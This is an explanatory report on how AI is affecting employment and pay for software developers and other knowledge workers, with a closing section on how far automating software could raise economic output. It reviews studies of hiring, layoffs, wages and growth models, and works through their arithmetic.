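A fall in the number of developers would not be enough to show that AI has taken over the whole job, because saturated demand for software would cause one too. If demand is saturated, growth in software output should slow as jobs disappear, whereas if AI has taken over the job, output should keep growing even as firms with rising sales of new software stop hiring developers. Official statistics might not show that growth, though. As long as they value in-house software by what firms pay developers, software that a firm makes without any developers will hardly count as output.

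## What has happened to developers' jobs?

The number of developers in the US is still growing, though more slowly than before ChatGPT. The clearest job losses are among developers at the start of their careers.

### The national picture

The broadest evidence comes from Crane and Soto. They use a government database that rates the importance of programming in each occupation from 1 to 5, and they count everyone in an occupation that scores above 2.76 as a coder. Besides software developers, programmers and web developers, this group includes database administrators, some scientists and people who program machine tools. Coders, by this definition, made up about 3.7% of US employment in 2022.

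Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year. Since then it has grown by about 1% a year. Some of that slowdown could reflect the fortunes of the industries that employ coders. To remove this part, Crane and Soto predict how the number of coders would have grown if it had kept pace with the rest of each industry's workforce:

predicted growth = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …

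Here s₁ is the share of coders who work in the first industry, and g₁ is the growth of that industry's other employment. If 60% of coders work in an industry where other employment grows by 3%, and 40% in one where it shrinks by 2%, the predicted growth in the number of coders is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1%. If the number actually falls by 2%, the three-point gap is specific to coders.

Coders were already falling behind this prediction by about one point a year before ChatGPT. Since then they have fallen behind by about four points a year. The difference, 3.2 points, is Crane and Soto's main result. Over three years, on a base of 5.7 million coders, a slowdown of 3% a year comes to

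5.7 million × (1 − 0.97³) ≈ 500,000 jobs.

Crane and Soto don't conclude that AI has eliminated 500,000 jobs. Many of the people who would have become coders found other work, and some may use their coding skills in jobs officially classified under other occupations, such as management.

It is also uncertain how much of the slowdown AI caused. The gap widens noticeably only in mid-2024, which would fit firms gradually adjusting to better models, but a formal test dates the break to June 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Crane and Soto suspect the test is picking up the end of the pandemic rather than AI. A tax change in 2022 also made research spending, including many developers' salaries, more expensive. The slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less. But when Crane and Soto make their definition of a coder about 25% narrower or wider, roughly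 half the results lose statistical significance.

Their method can also miss jobs that AI creates, which they illustrate with bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, and from 1980 the number of tellers fell far behind the number of other bank staff. But it stayed roughly flat, because lower branch costs and new regulations encouraged banks to open more branches. If AI helps software companies grow in the same way, the method would treat that growth as an industry trend and miss the coding jobs that come with it.

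Developers' average pay shows no visible break from its trend in 2022. The average could hide a fall, though, if firms now employ fewer juniors, because the remaining developers would be more experienced and better paid.

Newer figures do not show a collapse either. Bessen's count of developers reached a record in February 2026. *The data does not show mass unemployment* (Lemire, 2026) finds that developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay was slightly higher.

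Job postings for software developers are recovering from a deep slump. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), developer postings on the job site Indeed rose by almost 15% between February 2025 and October 2026, while postings for all jobs fell by 7%. Developer postings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, compared with about 37% below at the start of that period. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026.

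The recovery may not extend to technology companies. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) tracks openings at more than 9,000 of them and reports that demand for engineers has stalled. Both findings could be right, since most developers work outside the software industry.

Young developers are doing worse. The Stanford payroll study found that employment fell among young workers in occupations exposed to AI generally, and Tech Times UK cites a Stanford figure that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 has dropped by nearly 20% since 2024. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers as a whole.

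### What Copilot did to hiring

Unlike Crane and Soto, Raymond and Dillon can observe which employers use AI, because they have GitHub's records of who bought Copilot. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) The November 2026 version of their paper covers 5,414 multinational firms, which employ 38% of the US programming workforce. It combines GitHub's records with data on hires and departures, mostly from LinkedIn profiles.

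The estimate relies on the dates when firms' contracts with GitHub come up for review. A review makes Copilot easier to adopt because it brings together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who have to approve new software at a large company.

Twelve months after a review, firms were hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff a month than firms whose reviews had not yet happened. Technical staff here means people who build, test, run or secure software and related systems.

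That 7.6% understates what happened at firms that adopted Copilot because of a review. Many reviewed firms would have adopted it anyway, and many still hadn't adopted it a year later. The review raised the adoption rate by only 19.3 percentage points. If reviews affect hiring only by getting firms to adopt Copilot, about 19 firms in every 100 account for the whole difference. Raymond and Dillon therefore divide the effect on hiring by the effect on adoption. They do this in logarithms, where a 7.6% fall is −0.079:

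−0.079 / 0.193 ≈ −0.41, and e^(−0.41) ≈ 0.66.

Firms that adopted because of the review therefore hired about 34% fewer technical staff a month. The same calculation with quarterly data gives −0.34, which is the paper's main estimate of a 29% fall (e^(−0.34) ≈ 0.71). A firm that used to hire 55 technical workers a quarter would now hire about 39.

The 29% estimate is lower than the 36% quoted earlier, and less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%, so it doesn't rule out zero effect. The 7.6% gap is only just statistically significant.

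The calculation also fails if reviews affect hiring in some other way, for example because firms set their budgets at the same time. Raymond and Dillon test for this. Reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after the launch had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze would probably have reduced. Technical hiring fell mainly in the third and fourth quarters after a review, as firms rolled out the tool, whereas a budget cut would probably have reduced hiring sooner.

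Open postings for technical jobs also fell, by 14%. Each stayed open for about as long as before, which suggests that firms wanted fewer people and weren't struggling to find them.

### Fewer juniors, but no wave of dismissals

The average fall in hiring came from junior jobs that consist largely of coding. Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate how much of each technical role consists of work that Copilot helps with, such as writing, testing and debugging code. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware and products. Neither a role's share of coding nor its seniority was enough on its own to predict where hiring fell.

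Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. Hiring of experienced software engineers and of systems and infrastructure engineers did not change detectably. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into coding-heavy roles. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cuts that share to 52%.

This is surprising, because in experiments AI tends to speed up beginners most. But AI can make a worker faster and also easier to do without. Junior developers often write small, well-defined pieces of code that somebody else specifies and checks, and the experienced developers who used to hand them those pieces can now give them to Copilot. Experienced developers' own coding is harder to separate from decisions about how the whole system should work.

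Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New recruits to these jobs had about 1.3 more years of potential experience (years since their first degree) and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. External hires fell by about 13%, with no detectable change in internal hires.

Departures did not rise detectably after a review, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12%. This suggests that firms adjusted by hiring fewer people rather than dismissing staff. The total number of technical staff did not change detectably either, but the drop expected from reduced hiring would be too small for the study to detect. The average firm has 823 technical staff and hires about 18 a month, so 7.6% fewer hires comes to about 16 people a year, or 2% of the staff.

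The effect on a firm that adopted because of the review could be much larger. Going from 55 hires a quarter to 39 means 64 fewer a year, which would leave the average firm's technical staff about 8% smaller than it would otherwise be if departures stayed the same. Chen and Stratton's study of coding agents doesn't rule out an effect of that size.

Raymond and Dillon also checked whether firms had shifted work to India, where 58% of the firms had technical staff. AI could make offshore teams more attractive by easing communication and helping them understand unfamiliar code. It could also replace those teams if the work firms send abroad consists of the well-defined tasks that AI does best. Raymond and Dillon found no sign of a shift towards India, but their estimates are too imprecise to support a firmer conclusion.

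Copilot accounts for only part of the slump in technical hiring, which began in March 2022, ten months before the business version of Copilot came out. Between 2022 and 2024, quarterly technical hiring fell from about 55 people per firm to 39. Copilot accounts for about 19% of this drop if it affected only the firms that adopted it because of a review, and about 51% if it affected all adopters equally. Likely causes of the rest include interest rates, over-hiring in the pandemic and the tax change.

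The results may not apply to today's tools. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions and coding agents were not yet common in large companies. The firms are also unusually large and old, averaging about 8,300 employees and 47 years in age. A start-up might respond to cheaper coding by building more products and hiring more people.

The study also cannot show what happened in the economy as a whole. Juniors whom these firms did not hire may have found jobs at smaller ones, which would make the total job loss smaller than it looks. The loss could also be larger, if firms with Copilot took customers from firms without it.

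### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Company announcements suggest a larger effect on jobs. According to Lichtenberg, the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. A similar count by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, reached 214,218 by November 2026, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary.

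Employers announced 142,393 of these cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all announced job cuts but only about 0.1% of US jobs. Total cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), but cuts at technology companies rose 16% to 178,450. That figure includes everyone those companies laid off, such as recruiters and salespeople, so it doesn't show how many developers lost their jobs.

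The monthly figures are erratic. Employers blamed AI for 38,579 job cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. AI's usefulness can't have changed that much in so few months, so the count must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on how companies choose to explain them. The November rise did not come mainly from technology companies. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that insurers and makers of consumer products were now citing AI too.

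Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies use AI to make ordinary cost-cutting look better, a practice known as "AI washing". In February 2026 the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs, and its founder, Jack Dorsey, said that AI made smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its workforce during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. One of its data scientists, who was offered a large pay rise to stay but declined, wrote that AI had brought very limited productivity gains.

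Snap, the maker of the messaging app Snapchat, also cited AI when it cut about 1,000 jobs in April. An investor had been publicly demanding savings, and 150 of the cuts were to various roles in a single division, augmented reality. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected cuts to programming jobs across the company if AI had been the main reason. When the software company Intuit cut 3,000 jobs in May, the press blamed AI, but its chief executive said AI had nothing to do with it.

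Official forms give a very different picture from company announcements. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers that file notice of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI played a part. By late May 2026 only one company, Nespresso, had done so, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. Neither source is reliable on its own. A company may tell investors about AI in the hope of raising its share price, but it gains nothing by ticking the box and may attract unwelcome attention.

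AI can also cause layoffs without doing anyone's work. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were using. Companies may also cut jobs to pay for AI. Lichtenberg quotes Andy Challenger as saying that the money for some jobs is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the people.

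Financial pressure doesn't rule AI out as a cause, either. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports that the Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that firms have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. A firm might keep ten developers in a good year even though eight could do the work with AI, then dismiss two when sales fall. Both AI and the fall in sales would have contributed to the layoffs. Block's finances are therefore a reason to doubt Dorsey's explanation, but they don't disprove it. If Block kept improving its products as quickly as before without rehiring, that would be better evidence for his explanation.

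Layoffs are also a poor measure of AI's total effect, because they leave out the jobs that firms never advertise. As of June 2026, Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects. Goldman's count of announced layoffs averages about 5,000 a month. The two figures measure different things, but a net loss larger than the number of layoffs is consistent with Raymond and Dillon's finding that firms mostly adjust by hiring less.

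### Where will experienced developers come from?

If firms hire fewer junior developers now, they may run short of experienced ones later, a risk that Raymond and Dillon raise in their conclusion.

A shortage of experienced engineers caused by reduced junior hiring would develop slowly. In the data, experienced software engineers had finished their first degree about nine years earlier on average, and junior ones about five. Given that four-year difference, a cut in junior hiring in 2024 might start to reduce the supply of experienced engineers around 2028. In a country with 1,000 experienced engineers, where 5% leave the profession each year, 50 juniors must move up annually to keep the number steady. If only 30 do, the number falls to about 840 after ten years.

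Part of the problem is that simple coding used to offset the cost of training junior developers. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 a year and writes code it would otherwise have bought for $80,000. The net cost of training is then $20,000 a year. If AI can write the same code for $10,000, that cost rises to $90,000. The firm gets the money back only if the junior becomes a good developer and stays. A competitor can skip the expense and hire the developer afterwards, so each firm has a reason to leave training to others, even if all would be better off with more trained developers.

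Juniors can still learn at smaller firms, or start in jobs that involve less coding, such as infrastructure engineering, where Raymond and Dillon found no fall in junior hiring. If experienced developers become scarce, their pay should rise, which would give firms a reason to train people again and students a reason to enter the profession. But this would take years, because firms can't quickly train a junior to the level of someone with nine years' experience.

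AI might also take over experienced developers' work before any shortage arrives. Raymond and Dillon note that coding agents could extend the losses to more senior staff. The lack of juniors would then matter little to employers, but the people who couldn't get junior jobs would still be much worse off. But if people still have to decide what to build and check the results, a shortage of those who can do this well would slow software production and make their work more valuable. A widening pay gap between experienced and junior developers would be an early sign of this, though it wouldn't show up in Crane and Soto's figures for average pay.

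## Is other knowledge work changing in the same way?

Young office workers outside software are faring worse in the job market, much as young developers are, while total employment keeps growing. It is harder to tell how much of this AI has caused. Most of the evidence compares occupations more exposed to AI with less exposed ones, and it includes nothing as useful as the Copilot contract dates that Raymond and Dillon used.

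### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from a study of ADP's payroll records by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, revised in August 2026. ADP handles pay for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. The study follows a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month.

Its main measure of exposure is the task-by-task scale described earlier, with ratings by OpenAI's GPT-4. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes accountants, receptionists, customer service representatives and software developers. The least exposed fifth includes cleaners, plumbers and home health aides.

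The 19% shortfall among people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths is up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment in those fifths grew by about 10% among people aged 35 to 49.

The study finds no sign of job losses across the economy. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The shortfall among the young hardly affects the total because there are so few of them. People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), and about 57% of this age group worked in the two most exposed fifths. If those occupations had grown like the others, they would now have about 21 more young workers for every 100 they had then. The missing jobs come to

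0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 0.9%

of all the jobs that existed in November 2022.

As in software, the gap comes from hiring. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave than those in the least exposed jobs, but a gap in hiring rates opened after 2022. A firm that hires fewer graduates ends up with fewer young staff without dismissing anyone, because its existing staff get older. If a firm has 100 employees aged 22 to 25, and 25 of them turn 26 each year, hiring only 20 new ones shrinks the group to 95.

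Developers and customer service staff show the pattern clearly. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that employment among developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025, with similar findings for customer service. Some press reports date the fall from 2024, which makes it look faster than it was. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard, last updated in October 2026, still shows large losses among the youngest developers, modest losses among somewhat older ones, and growth among the rest. In customer service, employment has fallen among people up to 30 and grown among everyone older. Among home health aides, by contrast, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

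Software jobs do not account for the overall result. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude all computer occupations, the gap in young people's job growth between the most and least AI-exposed fifths of occupations narrows only from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Using records of conversations with Claude, the study separates automation, where a person hands over a whole task such as formatting a document, from complementary use, where the person works with the AI, for example to improve a marketing plan. In occupations with one standard deviation more automation, job growth for workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower. This link weakens steadily with age. Complementary use had no clear link with employment for young workers and a small positive link for workers over 40.

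One possible reason is that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. Consistent with this, young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on textbook knowledge, but the link is not statistically significant once the study accounts for how many workers have degrees.

### Could something else explain the gap?

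Brynjolfsson and colleagues test rival explanations by adjusting for other differences between occupations. The table shows how far job growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI lagged growth in the least exposed fifth between November 2022 and June 2026. It covers firms with records going back to 2018, and the 95% intervals are based on the study's standard errors.

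| Adjusting for | Gap (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. But adjusting for how sensitive jobs are to interest rates makes no difference, because the most sensitive jobs, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure. The gap also kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss an effect on office jobs.

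The timing also suggests that AI was not the only cause. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the decline in exposed jobs becomes statistically significant only in 2024 when the broadest set of controls is used, and factors other than AI probably drove the earlier declines. In a February note, the lab (2026) said that the steep fall in employment among young developers had various causes.

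Exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed fifth, and it has since fallen about 30. The end of a temporary pandemic boom could explain the loss of the first 13 points, which were gone by November 2022, but not the further 17-point decline. That decline is weaker evidence against a lasting change that began in the pandemic.

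Remote work is such a change, and Lambert and Schindler (2026) find that it largely accounts for the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring in data from online profiles and job advertisements. In the payroll data, accounting for remote work shrinks the gap only from 18 points to 15. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in junior hiring. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data, and neither side has shown which data are better for this purpose.

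Education is the more serious problem. No more than 35% of workers have degrees in any of the least exposed occupations, so comparing exposed and unexposed jobs is close to comparing graduate and non-graduate jobs. Anything that hurt young graduates generally, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, would look like an effect of AI. Adjusting for education halves the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs.

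But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect, if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn at college. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 18 and 9 points as the ends of a range. They also find the pattern in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which a problem specific to graduates could not explain.

National surveys show a much weaker pattern. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 points, with an interval from −5.5 to +1.1. The payroll data give 13.2 points for the same period. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing far better than those in unexposed ones.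 Changes in how the Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference, since the unweighted gap is 4.7 points.

A government survey supports the payroll study for the office jobs that most resemble software work. But the 19% figure does not reliably describe young Americans in general, because the ADP clients in the sample are mostly large firms that have existed for years. Some of the people those firms did not hire may work at smaller or newer ones.

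### Government records and Danish workplaces

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, avoids the problem of an unrepresentative payroll sample by using government records that match employers with employees. These records don't show occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states, such as insurance in Ohio, by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell 12.4% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

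Again the main cause was a drop in hiring, which began immediately. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because firms had fewer young employees to measure it against. A firm that hires 20 people a year when it has 100 young staff has a hiring rate of 20%. If it later has 80 young staff and hires 16, the rate is still 20%.

Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the decline, or about 3 of the 12.4 points, to monetary policy. Some of the trends also shifted around the start of the pandemic. An immediate effect is a little suspicious, because few firms can have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks. Firms may instead have held back on hiring because of what they expected AI to do.

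Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report similar relative declines without AI, during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. Young people in these industries may simply suffer more whenever firms cut back on hiring.

According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) find the same differences by age in Denmark. But employment changes at individual firms were unrelated to whether the firm encouraged its staff to use AI. If AI had replaced young workers, one would expect larger losses at the firms that encouraged its use most.

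This is some of the best evidence against an AI explanation, though it isn't decisive. Staff can use AI heavily without encouragement, and a firm can stop hiring in anticipation of AI before it uses much. There is also US evidence for an AI explanation. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026), in the same summary, find that junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI compared with firms that don't, while senior employment hardly changes.

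### What can a finding of "no effect" rule out?

Several studies find no link between AI exposure and total employment. The Budget Lab at Yale, for example, finds little relationship between the two in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Meng and Chen asked how large a job loss such studies could miss.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans aged 18 to 64 spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI, and said it saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their hours. For the period that matches the Yale comparison, each hour with AI saved about 0.36 hours. At that rate, someone who uses AI for two hours of a 40-hour week, or 5% of it, saves about 43 minutes, or 1.8% of the week.

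Now suppose that employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, so that employment fell by about 1.8%. Meng and Chen call this full conversion. To see whether the data exclude it, they write the change in an occupation's employment as

Δ log L = −q × (share of work time spent using AI),

where q measures how strongly employment responds. With full conversion, q is about 0.36. Their re-estimate of the Yale comparison excludes only values above 0.39, which in this example means a fall of about 2%. Full conversion remains possible. A second re-estimate, based on work by Chandar, gives the same answer, with a limit of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35. A third comparison, which uses official occupation statistics, would need a margin of error less than half its present size to rule out full conversion.

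None of this means that the job losses happened. The calculation also assumes that employment responds the same way in every occupation and that AI use rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. Meng and Chen acknowledge that they chose some of their methods after seeing the results. Workers may also misjudge how much time they save, as developers did in METR's first trial.

Even so, the calculation changes how one should read the studies that found no effect. People still used AI for so little of their time that even the worst case would have eliminated only about 2% of jobs. On the same assumptions, the Yale data count against a loss of 10%, but they provide very little evidence about what would happen if people used AI for half their working hours.

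### Has pay fallen instead?

If employers need less human work, they can cut pay as well as jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. By contrast, a July 2026 study from the asset manager Apollo finds slower wage growth but no detectable loss of jobs.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, an Apollo study by Edlich and Slok (2026), uses government wage data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 to compare occupations where Claude's records cover at least half the work with all the others. After 2023, real pay in the exposed group fell about 6.7% behind. This gap is cumulative, not annual, because it compares average pay before and after that point. Edlich and Slok put the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. The gap was 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations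 and not statistically significant in the highest-paid quarter.

Their estimate of the effect on jobs is too imprecise to be reassuring, with a 95% interval that runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%. They also estimate large, statistically significant job losses in service occupations and in the second-lowest-paid quarter, although both subgroups are small.

Differences between the studies could explain why they disagree about pay. Apollo's exposed group contains only 11 occupations, as Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out, so one or two unusual ones could sway the result. Stanford's two most exposed fifths hold about two-thirds of the jobs in its sample. If AI has cut pay only where people use it most, a comparison that broad could miss the effect.

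The Stanford figures also leave out bonuses, commissions, tips and company shares, which are often a large part of pay in exposed occupations. An employer that wants to spend less on staff may find it easier to cut bonuses than salaries.

Apollo's longer baseline creates a different problem, because the method assumes that pay in the two groups would have moved in parallel without AI. If pay in the exposed occupations had been falling by 1.2% a year relative to other pay since 2015, the calculation would show a gap of about 6.6% even if AI had no effect. Edlich and Slok acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have affected their results.

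As with developers' average pay, a shift towards more experienced staff could hide a pay cut. The payroll data follow individuals, which allows a partial check and makes the Stanford evidence the stronger of the two on pay within a given job. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs. Among young new hires, starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure.

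People can lose income without any job paying less, however, if they end up in lower-paying jobs. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by what they studied. It found that employment among those with the most AI-exposed degrees was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings were 13% lower, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Suppose someone who would have earned $60,000 as a junior analyst takes a $40,000 job in a shop. That person has lost a third of their income, but a study of pay by occupation would miss the loss because neither job's pay has changed.

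### Freelancers and rewritten jobs

Freelance work should react to AI sooner than employment does. A company that needs fewer articles or translations can stop ordering them immediately, whereas a company with a staff translator has to dismiss that person or wait for them to leave. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) reviews studies of online marketplaces and reports that they generally find lower demand or lower earnings for freelancers whose work AI can easily do, such as writers and translators.

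These freelancers may show what will happen to office workers later, but they are an unusual group. Clients often buy only a finished text from them, while a staff writer may also interview people, deal with lawyers and decide what is worth publishing. As in software, a job with more of these tasks is harder to replace.

Firms can also change a job without cutting it. Wang and colleagues analysed 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025, and used a language model to judge what share of the tasks in each advertisement AI could speed up. That share rose until early 2022, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, about 52% of the decline came from firms advertising fewer jobs with many such tasks, and about 39% from firms changing the tasks within similar jobs. The rest came from the combination of the two.

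To see the difference, suppose half of all advertisements are for copywriters, 60% of whose tasks are exposed, and half are for nurses, 20% of whose tasks are exposed. Average exposure is 40%. If copywriters' share of advertisements drops to 40%, the average falls to 36%. It also falls to 36% if the mix stays the same but firms change the copywriting jobs so that only 52% of their tasks are exposed. The second change would not show up in a count of copywriters. It is also ambiguous evidence about AI, because what an employer asks for in an advertisement may differ from what the new employee does.

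### The national unemployment rate

US unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). Employers added 29,000 jobs that month. Neither figure is a sign of mass unemployment.

Unemployment has not jumped among recent graduates either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined June, July and August 2026 because graduates' unemployment is especially high in summer and 2026 might be the first year with enough AI use at work to affect it. The rate did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't looking for one adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there is still no significant increase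 in 2026.

Unemployment can stay steady despite the fall in young people's employment in exposed jobs if they take other jobs, as some graduates in the Census Bureau study did, or stay in education. But finding other work may be getting harder. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses the ADP data, shows that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 4.3% in the year to June 2026, while employment in the least exposed jobs did not grow.

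That fits what the economists Rodgers and Kassens call a "low-hire, low-fire" economy, in which firms keep their staff but recruit few people. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers*, they weigh AI against other possible causes, such as a general fall in demand for labour and the decline of manufacturing. According to Higher Ed Dive, they link about a third of the rise in unemployment among people aged 18 to 24 to growing demand for AI skills. Training could help more with that problem than with AI doing young people's work.

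## Would automating software transform the rest of the economy?

If AI made all software free and unlimited tomorrow, the United States would become only about 2% richer, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a paper by two Stanford economists.

Software makes up about 2% of US output, and most goods and services require more than software. A hospital with perfect software still needs nurses, beds and drugs. Economists call tasks like nursing *weak links* because they are essential to production and so limit total output, however well the other tasks are done.

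### The arithmetic of weak links

Call the amount of software S, the amount of everything else N, and total output Y. How far extra software can make up for a shortage of everything else depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ. When σ is 0.5, the standard formula for combining them is

1/Y = a/N + b/S,

where a and b are fixed weights. As S grows without limit, b/S shrinks to zero. But a/N stays the same, so output remains finite.

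In a competitive market, software's share of national income, s, equals the share of b/S in the total on the right. Removing b/S leaves 1 − s of that total. Since the total is 1/Y, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s).

With s at 2%, the factor is 1/0.98 ≈ 1.02, which is the 2% gain. If AI did the same for all knowledge work, and knowledge work earned half of national income (a round number for illustration), output would double. For any σ below 1, the same steps give a factor of (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

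| Share of the economy that becomes unlimited | Output at σ = 0.2 | Output at σ = 0.3 | Output at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their main calculations. In a later essay by Jones, replacing half of all inputs raises output by 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). The 19% gain matches a σ of 0.2.

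The best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti also cite studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly put that elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7. In their model, σ can't be higher than the elasticity between capital and labour.

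The 2% share is less certain because it is based on the publishing industry, which includes software companies, and so probably misses much of the software that other firms write for themselves. But even if the true share were 5%, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be only about 5%.

A bigger problem is that the calculation holds everything else constant, so it leaves out what people could do with the free software, such as designing better robots or discovering drugs.

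### Jones and Tonetti's growth model

To include such effects, Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which machines gradually take over tasks from people. A firm switches a task to machines when they become cheaper. The two cost the same at that moment, so the gain comes only afterwards, as machines improve faster than people. They estimate that in US business since 1950, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87% of its growth in productivity (output per unit of capital and labour combined).

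No official statistics show what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT. They had it list the essential tasks in each industry, keeping to tasks that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. They took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year:

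0.67 × 0.983^73 ≈ 0.19.

Workers still received 58% of business income in 2023, even though people did only 19% of the tasks. The weak-links explanation is that tasks done by machines become cheap, so much of the money goes to the tasks people still do.

The estimates from ChatGPT are the least reliable part of the paper. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum gap between machines' and people's rates of improvement would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

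The model also has a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks, including research tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output funds more research, which produces more ideas.

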